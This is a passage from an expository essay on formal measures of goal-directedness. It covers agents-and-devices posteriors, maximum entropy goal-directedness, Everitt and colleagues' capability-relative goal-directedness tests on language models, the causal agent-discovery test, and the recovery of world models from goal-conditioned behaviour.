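The speed prior also creates the opposite problem, because it doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning. Any device can be turned into an agent by rewarding whatever the device would do. This conversion adds only b bits to the description and removes the penalty for running time. If b is 10, any device that needs more than 1,024 steps per output will look more like an agent than a device. Orseau and colleagues anticipate that almost everything might then look like an agent, and suggest reducing the weight of each goal from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

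This correction works well against disguised devices. If a device's program is 100 bits long, the disguise now takes 220 bits instead of 110, so it is preferred only if the device takes more than 2¹²⁰ steps per output, which no real machine could. But the correction also penalises long goals that aren't disguises. It adds only 10 bits to a goal that takes 10 bits to describe, but 10,000 to one that takes 10,000, as a person's might. That is far more than the interpreter and running time are likely to add for a device that imitates the person, so even someone who pursued such a goal perfectly would probably be classed as a device.

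Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling as an example, without deriving it. Whether it helps also depends on which speed prior is used. Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weights of 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t. That version already doubles the length penalty for devices, so doubling the penalty for goals only makes the two equal. A disguised device then becomes more probable than the undisguised one again once the undisguised one needs more than about a million steps per output.

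### The no-go challenge and the observer

McGregor and colleagues see their no-go theorem about deterministic policies as a challenge to this approach. In their formal paper, they add that the approach presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether anyone could use it to tell the two apart, even in principle.

The theorem alone doesn't refute the classifier, which depends on how much prior weight the fitting goals have, not just on whether one exists. Few behaviours have a short goal. *Goals and short descriptions*, an online essay, makes the related point that most lookup tables are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the table can generate them. A complete rule table for the gridworld's devices takes 48 bits, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. There are only 1,024 descriptions of 10 bits, so goals of that length can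 account for at most 1,024 of those tables. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation when a system's behaviour matches a table that has such a short goal.

However, the same calculation applies to short rules that mention no goal, such as "turn at walls". A short description is evidence that the behaviour is regular, and following walls is as regular as going to a balloon. To tell a goal from a rule, the observer has to compare the lengths of their descriptions, and the imitation argument limits what that comparison can establish.

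Orseau and colleagues can reply that they only classified systems relative to an observer. The posterior measures how much sense it makes for a particular observer to call the system an agent, given that observer's background knowledge and biases. They even suggest priors that depend on how much computing the observer can do.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this relativity to every part of the concept of agency. They argue that before calling something an agent, one must decide where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have that goal, and only a further principle can rule the goal out as meaningless. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a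 formal definition of such a frame to later work.

This reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Two observers who agree on the lists and the weights must also agree that the direct route favours an agent by 940 to 1. But if one of them insists on counting the shortest-walk rule as a device, the route can't settle their disagreement. McGregor and colleagues would probably accept this, since they too regard the intentional stance as optional.

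### AlphaGo's policy network

Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network as their example of a reactive system that is tempting to describe in terms of goals. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Without searching ahead, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

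Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give a later, more striking example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a network to predict how a leading chess engine would value each move. Without explicit search, the network reached grandmaster level in online blitz games against people.

A "reactive" network here needs no memory of earlier moves and runs no separate search program, but it may still use information about future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activations with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line, and they found that the network relies on such information in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned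 look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

The short description of AlphaGo's network, "it wants to win at Go", predicts particular moves only if the observer can work out which moves are best, and nobody can do that by exhaustive search in Go. The observer could work out the best moves in the gridworld, so this problem didn't arise there.

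A weaker observer can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Someone who plays badly can't guess Kasparov's moves any better than the opponent's moves, but can predict the outcome by knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it. The classifier doesn't count this prediction, because it scores the outputs and not what they lead to. Someone who knew only the rules of Go and the goal of winning would have to spread probability over about 250 moves and might score little better than guessing.

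Now suppose the observer could identify the best moves. Suppose also that the network always plays its top-rated move, that its weights take 100 million bits to write down, and that the goal-based description needs 2 bits per move to record the network's departures from best play. The goal-based description would be shorter for the first 50 million moves, or about 670,000 games. After that, the list of weights would be the better explanation, because it also predicts the network's mistakes.

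## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with reaction rules, so their answer depends on which rules the observer lists. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a goal with random guessing. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance.

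### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

To score this mouse, an observer needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence, because otherwise a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random (highest-entropy) policy that attains it, because a less random one would build in extra assumptions. This mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the most random policy with that average treats both sides alike. Another mouse could average 0.6 by always going to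 cheese on the left and going to cheese on the right 60% of the time, but wanting cheese doesn't explain the difference between sides.

They then find which of these policies best predicts the observed policy π, and subtract the score of uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π′(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ].

Π_U contains the most random policy for each attainable utility. The system takes action a_t in state s_t, where it has n_t actions to choose from. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy π.

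For a single decision, the policies in Π_U are Boltzmann policies. The predicted mouse heads for the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β measures how strongly the mouse favours better actions. Setting β = ln 2 gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the observed mouse's behaviour. The expected log score of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

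| Chance of heading for the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

### Longer tasks

In an MDP with several steps, the most random policies are "soft-optimal". One computes them backwards from the last step, where the value Q_β of an action is just its expected utility. At every earlier step,

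Q_β(s_t, a_t) = E[ U_t + (1/β) ln Σ_a′ exp(β Q_β(s_{t+1}, a′)) ],

and the policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β Q_β(s, a)). The Boltzmann-rational agent of inverse reinforcement learning chose as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. A soft-optimal agent instead values the next state at what an equally fallible agent would earn there, plus a bonus for having many ways to proceed.

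The algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy and compares its expected utility with that of the observed system. It raises β if the observed system's utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. With β = 1, for example, the predicted mouse averages 0.76, which is more than the observed mouse's 0.6, so β falls until it reaches 0.69. This procedure can't get stuck at a second-best β, because the log score is a concave function of β. The observer must be able to run policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

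The difference between the two expected utilities is also the slope of the log score as β changes. The observed policy therefore affects the slope only through its expected utility. Since every policy scores 0 at β = 0, any two policies with the same expected utility have the same MEG. The mouse that does better on the left also gets 0.19, although an observer who knew its habit could beat chance by 0.36. When the utility function is known, MEG therefore measures performance on a new scale.

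### What the definition guarantees

MEG is never negative. Its maximum is the sum of ln n_t over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is uniquely best or uniquely worst. The maximum grows with the length of the task, so a perfect mouse scores 0.69 in one trial and 6.9 in ten. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and longer tasks provide more evidence.

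Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. Earlier methods that fixed β in advance lack this property. With β = 1, doubling the utility improves the log score for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour is the same. For the 80% mouse, doubling lowers the log score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this because halving β cancels the doubling.

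The table is symmetrical because the multiplier can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high for wanting cheese as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two results are equally unlikely to be accidents. They also offer a signed version, in which the score is negative when a system does worse than random. Only the signed version settles Armstrong and Mindermann's choice between a reward and its negative, and it relies on the assumption that systems want what they tend to bring about. That is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

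A system also scores 0 for any utility that its actions can't affect. All policies then earn the same utility, so the most random one is uniform guessing, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. This rules out the doom environment of McGregor and colleagues, where success never occurs.

### When the utility function is unknown

If the observer doesn't know what the system's goal might be, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in some class achieves. The class might contain every function of certain target variables, such as the mouse's final position. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

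They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent up one extra square. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The experimenters made the task easier by extending the goal region to two, three and four squares along the top row and the last column. Each time, they computed an optimal policy and scored it.

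| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half as the task gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for the best utility found hardly changes.

To see why in a simpler case, suppose a mouse chooses among four doors and always takes door A. If only door A hides cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts its choice perfectly, and its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39. If doors A and B both hide cheese, the same goal gives each a probability of one half, so MEG falls to 0.69. If all four doors hide cheese, MEG is 0. But an observer who can choose the utility can suppose that the mouse cares only about what is behind door A, and MEG is 1.39 again. Similarly, the optimal policy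 in CliffWorld always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that counts only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know *which* goal a system has. With four goal squares, the true reward scores 18.9 and the utility found by the search scores 35.4. If we treat that difference as evidence, a typical run gives odds of about 15 million to 1 in favour of a goal that the experimenters didn't use. The method assumes that an agent chooses at random among equally good options, so an agent that always breaks ties the same way appears to have a narrower goal.

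In another experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy for the original reward but made a random move with probability ε at each step. Scores fell towards zero as ε rose, and scores for the true reward fell very fast. At ε = 0.1, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the agent was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. A soft-optimal agent makes mistakes mostly where they lose little reward, so it would have to act very randomly to get as little reward as this agent did. MEG can therefore be low for an agent that pursues exactly the supposed goal if its mistakes don't fit the model of error.

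### Goals along the way

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a student's studying affects university admission only through an exam grade, the student's MEG for the grade is at least as high as for admission. We can give each grade a utility equal to the expected utility of the admission outcome given that grade. Any way of studying then has the same expected utility whether we score it by grade or by admission, so any prediction we can make from the goal of admission, we can also make from the goal of a good grade.

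The grade is a pseudo-terminal goal, meaning that the student seems to want it for its own sake. The theorem requires that all the effects of studying pass through the grade. If hard work also impresses a teacher who writes a reference, the student might appear much less interested in the grade than in admission.

The theorem means that an observer can detect goal-directedness without looking far ahead. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided tomorrow's state includes everything through which its choices affect next week. But it also means that the final goal is harder to identify, because the intermediate goal always predicts the behaviour at least as well and may predict it better. For example, if an A and a B both secure admission, a student who always gets an A will score higher for wanting As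 than for wanting admission.

### How the choice of variables decides the score

If the utility can depend on a system's own actions and the inputs it responds to, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the observer can choose a utility that rewards whatever the system does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. The heater controller and the push-button lamp would both get the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by keeping actions out of the target variables. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

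An observer can also leave out too much. Suppose a robot is ordered to fetch either a red box or a blue one, the two orders are equally likely, and it always obeys. If the utility depends only on which box it fetches, the robot seems to choose at random and scores 0. If the utility may also depend on the order, it scores 0.69. The level of detail matters too, since "got some cheese" and "got this piece of cheese" are different variables. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

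A high score also doesn't show that a system has a goal. If a heater's switch is jammed on in a room that gets warmer whenever the heat is on, the goal of making the room as hot as possible predicts the switch perfectly and gets the maximum score of 0.69 at every step. In the room described earlier, turning the heat on corrects a cold reading, leaving it off corrects a hot one, and the choice makes no difference after a middling one. The working controller therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of a comfortable room after cold and hot readings, but 0 after middling ones. MEG gives the broken device the higher score because it compares the goal only with guessing. The agents-and-devices posterior would also include the rule "always on" in the comparison.

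One could instead allow any variables and penalise complicated utilities. Xu and Rivera (2024) do something similar with a trained classifier in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generated policies from two kinds of reward function: "sparse" ones, which give rewards in only a few states, and ones with rewards drawn for every state. In a simulated taxi task, they trained 50 policies of each kind for 10,000 episodes, and a neural network learned to tell the two kinds apart fairly reliably. This method doesn't require naming a goal, but the classifier detects resemblance to policies with sparse rewards, so it relies on the assumption that real goals are sparse. An agent that wants a smooth ride throughout, rather than just to reach one address, has a goal that isn't sparse.

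### Objections from missing cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* critiques MEG in detail. Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the grid. Every strategy for pursuing cheese is then equally good, including wandering about. They object that, unless qualified, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

That doesn't follow for MEG, which is 0 for every mouse in this grid. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so a score of 0 can't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this fits the interpretation of MEG as evidence, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

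The definition also deals with Rajcic and Søgaard's "cheese-craving stone", which can't move. The stone has only one option at each step, and ln 1 is 0, so it scores 0. In another example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse also scores 0, because the proof needs only the premise that all policies earn the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on whether one says that the mouse's moves affect the utility, but the score is 0 either way. The score can be positive only if the observer lets the utility depend on something that the moves do change, such as the route to the hole.

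Their objection about the level of detail, which also applies to the agents-and-devices test, is harder to answer. If a grid contains one piece of cheese, the narrower and broader goals all predict the same moves and get the same score. An observer could try to separate these goals by changing the grid, such as by swapping the cheese for another food. If the grid contains several pieces and the mouse always goes to the same one, the narrowest goal will get the highest MEG score, as it did in CliffWorld. The observer also has to decide whether cream cheese counts as cheese when choosing the variables, because this can't be worked out from the definition.

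They also add a second mouse. Each mouse smells the cheese, watches the other and decides where to go at the same moment, so each decision depends on the other. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move removes the loop, and one mouse's policy can then be treated as a fixed part of the other's environment. But the resulting score applies only against an opponent with that policy. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other's best response depends on whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling both mice as reasoning about each other takes a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

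MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that such scores aren't objective, because they start from Dennett's view and warn that the choice of variables matters. MEG depends on that choice, much as the agents-and-devices posterior depends on the observer's lists of rules and goals.

### Separating effort from ability in language models

The 80% mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may smell perfectly well and not care very much. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures ignore differences in capability. They define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system uses the capabilities it has:

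GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the system's average return on the task, R_random is the average return from random actions, and R_capable is the best average return possible with the system's capabilities. If the 80% mouse can't smell any better, R_capable is 0.6 and the mouse's GD is 1. If it could find the cheese every time, R_capable is 1 and its GD is 0.6. The stone's GD is 0/0, which is undefined.

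Everitt and colleagues estimated the capabilities of language models from subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers add the errors from this subtask to the true heights of the blocks and calculate which two the model would choose if it measured as carefully in the main task as in the subtask. They repeat this 10,000 times to get R_capable.

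With four blocks, a tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, its GD is (16.5 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.83.

Three other tasks test different abilities. In the first, the model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions change at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The third combines all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

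Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. Repeated measurements would have helped, since averaging 16 readings of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to using their full abilities that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short.

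The results also show that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance. No model was perfect at building equal towers despite the interruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at following a building plan when that was their only task, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

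The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also largely matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it near its full ability. Conversation length wasn't the main reason models did worse on larger tasks. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

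These conclusions assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was as careless on the subtasks as on the full task would seem less capable, and its GD could be 1. The measure also considers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. A low GD may therefore mean that a model is pursuing a different goal effectively.

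*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines the same problem in a navigation task. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a full view of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. These drops could reflect limited ability, weak pursuit of the goal, or both, so the researchers also probed the model's internal states. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't merely favouring certain layouts.

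The model did, however, tend to pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

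Under MEG, the goal of reaching the square predicts an even split between the two routes. A utility that also gives the key a small value could predict the 67.3%. If each run counts as a single choice of route, adding this value improves the score by about 0.06 per run.

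## What changing the environment can add

Changing the grid revealed the model's habit of collecting useless keys. More generally, an observer can look for a system's goal by changing what its actions lead to. Someone who crosses a road to buy milk will stop crossing if the shop moves to their side, but a wind-up toy will cross anyway.

### Watching one agent in many environments

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities about reward that no experiment can remove, such as scale and zero point, from those that remain because the observer has seen too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and prefer the shortest routes that pass through y. An experimenter who moves the walls can find out whether y is rewarding and, if so, how much. In one maze, the agent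 goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

An experimenter with complete control over the effects of actions can find the whole reward function quickly, if rewards depend only on the state.

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair is better. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so seven experiments find the best of 100 states and seven more find the worst. Give these the values 1 and 0.
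2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with probability q, and otherwise to the worst. If a state is worth 0.3, the agent gambles at q = 1/2, stays at 1/4 and gambles at 3/8, so its value lies between 0.25 and 0.375. The experimenter can test every state at once, and ten experiments find each value to within about a thousandth.

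Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They prove that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most rewards needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy would.

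All this assumes that the agent has the same reward in every environment and acts optimally in each, so it must know how each one works. The heater controller shows what can go wrong when it doesn't. Suppose an observer watches the controller in a room that the heater warms, then in one that the heater cools, and assumes that it acts optimally in both. The observer would infer from the first room that the controller likes middling temperatures at least as much as extreme ones, and from the second that it likes extreme temperatures at least as much as middling ones. Among rewards that depend only on temperature, only a constant one fits both rooms, so the observer would conclude that the controller is indifferent to temperature. But the controller may have no way to detect that the heater has changed.

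### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of adaptation to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that wants to maximise profit would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the agents-and-devices test could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

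Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If q falls to 0.1, or p falls to 0.25, the percentages swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left.

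Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable to describe such changes. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is p for position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for its choice. An experimenter can use these variables to look for agents.

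1. Vary one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one changes. The mouse's decision rule changes with both p and q.
2. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to p, so its position mattered only as a means to something else. Its response to q passes the corresponding test, because getting the cheese has no further effects to remove.
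3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse now stops adapting to q, it was adapting because of what its choice could achieve.

The choice therefore counts as a decision, and getting the cheese counts as the goal it serves. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention and always break ties the same way. They also assume that only decisions respond in the way these steps detect, so the proof doesn't rule out that something other than an agent might respond like this.

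The mouse must also be able to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing p or q over many trials and measuring the mouse's behaviour after it has settled. Changing them for a single trial would reveal nothing, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

A finished thermostat usually fails this test, because it carries on as before if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning generally fails, but the training process passes, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

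### What a complete transducer already contains

A changed environment can affect a finished system only through the inputs it sends. Let h_t be everything that has happened before step t. Let e(x_t | h_t) be the environment's probability of sending input x_t, and π(y_t | h_t, x_t) the system's probability of responding with output y_t. The probability of a whole run of T steps is then

P(x_1, y_1, …, x_T, y_T) = ∏_t e(x_t | h_t) π(y_t | h_t, x_t).

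Moving the system to a new environment changes e but not π. A complete transducer gives π for every history, so anyone who has it and knows how the new environment works can calculate what the system would do there without running the experiment. For example, the six rules imply that the heater controller will keep a cold room cold if turning on the heater cools the room.

This is compatible with Amin and Singh's result, because in inverse reinforcement learning a "fully known policy" usually means a policy for one environment. If a mouse looks at the maze before it moves, the walls are among its inputs, and its complete transducer includes its choices in every maze. In each new maze, the observer sees another part of that transducer. The observer can infer a reward from these choices only by assuming that the mouse acts well in all mazes. Without that assumption, even a complete transducer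 fits Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs.

New environments are very useful to an observer who has only a limited record. From the log of a hard winter, the observer couldn't tell the heater controller from a switch that jams on, but could after a single warm afternoon. Changing the environment may also be the only practical way to produce some inputs, such as the sights and smells a mouse would meet in a new maze.

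If we already know everything a system does, we can get further evidence about its goals only by intervening on the process that produced its behaviour. Suppose a plumber cuts a plug to fit a pipe, and a rock of the same shape happens to block another pipe. No test of the two objects could tell them apart. But if the pipes had been wider, the plumber would have cut a larger plug, while the rock would have been the same size. Similarly, we could tell the heater controller's engineers, before they design it, that the heater cools the room. If they then build a controller with the opposite rules, that is evidence that they chose the original rules for their effect on the room.

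Such evidence shows what the training process responds to, which may differ from what the trained policy responds to. Suppose a training process rewards a policy for reaching a target that is always in the top right corner. The policy may learn to go to that corner whether or not the target is there. Retraining with the target elsewhere would produce a policy that goes to the new location. This would show that the training process responds to the target's location, but not that the original policy does.

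Whether a redesign adds evidence depends on what we count as the system. It adds evidence beyond the controller's complete behaviour. But the engineer and controller together form a larger system whose inputs include news about the heater, and a complete transducer of that system would already include the redesign.

### Systems that learn from their inputs

Some systems adapt without anyone redesigning them. Suppose a heater controller tries both outputs from time to time, records how much the room warms after each, and mostly uses the more effective one when the room is cold. In a room where turning on the heating lowers the temperature, the controller would start with the usual rule and later reverse it. The controller can pass Kenton and colleagues' test if the experimenter waits for it to learn.

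This controller has many more causal states than the original, because different records of past warming lead to different outputs later. But its transducer already contains the whole learning process, including the reversal. If its records are limited in size, a long enough table could produce the same behaviour. A frozen policy can also adapt in this way if it was trained to learn from recent inputs.

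A cruder controller that reverses its rules after ten cold readings in a row would also adapt to a room where turning on the heater lowers the temperature. But it would still reverse its rules if someone unplugged the heater during a cold spell, when its output no longer affected the room, so it fails the third step of the test. Nothing would lead the learning controller to reverse its rules in this case, because neither output warms the room more than the other. An observer with both complete transducers could work this out without running the test. For systems that learn from their inputs, the test therefore helps interpret complete behaviour but adds no evidence.

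### When the goal is an input

Some systems, such as robots that take instructions, receive their goals as inputs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such a system is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its behaviour alone.

The environment is an MDP without a reward, with finitely many states, each of which the system can reach from any other. The system observes the state fully and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The system must achieve each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible system would. Richens and colleagues then recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

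√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

They do this by offering the system bets. Suppose a heating system accepts goals, and turning on the heat has a 0.3 probability of making a cold room middling. An observer gives the system a goal it can meet in two ways. It can output "off" first, and then succeed if the heat warms a cold room on at most k of 20 attempts, or it can output "on" first, and succeed if the heat warms it on more than k. The system's first output shows which bet it has taken.

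| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24% | 76% | more than 4 |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | at most 6 |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | at most 7 |

A perfect system switches bets at k = 6, so the observer estimates the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. A system with δ = 0.5 might switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. Twenty attempts correspond to a depth of 41. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.10 for the perfect system and 0.14 for the other. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth increases.

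Goals that the system must achieve in a single step reveal much less. To make a cold room middling at the next step, the system only has to identify which output is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that behaviour on such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

They also tested a simplified recovery procedure on a simulated agent with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, and its average error fell roughly as 1/√n.

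Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy, whereas this method infers the environment from the goal and the policy. It therefore assumes that the system pursues the goals it receives. An observer can partly check this by having the system choose between "at most 20 successes in 20 attempts", which is true in any environment, and "more than 20", which is impossible. A system that regularly chooses the second isn't trying to achieve its stated goals, or is very bad at it. But passing this check doesn't reveal how the system works, because the goals are inputs and a complete transducer already includes the response to each one. Richens and colleagues don't say whether the system uses the recovered model to plan.

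Handling a change in the environment can require knowledge that handling a change of goal doesn't. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent that performs well under a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always change in the same step. A system that knows how both respond to its actions can reach any combination of the two that those actions allow. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the system also needs to know that the reading depends on the temperature and not the reverse.

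Later work relaxes the competence assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows agents to choose at random. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent that ignores the past and never randomises will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. It therefore tests one transition at a time. With 20 trials and a true probability of 0.3, its bound on the error is about 0.02 for a perfect agent and 0.06 at δ = 0.1. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify what an agent knows about an environment only if we already know how that environment works.

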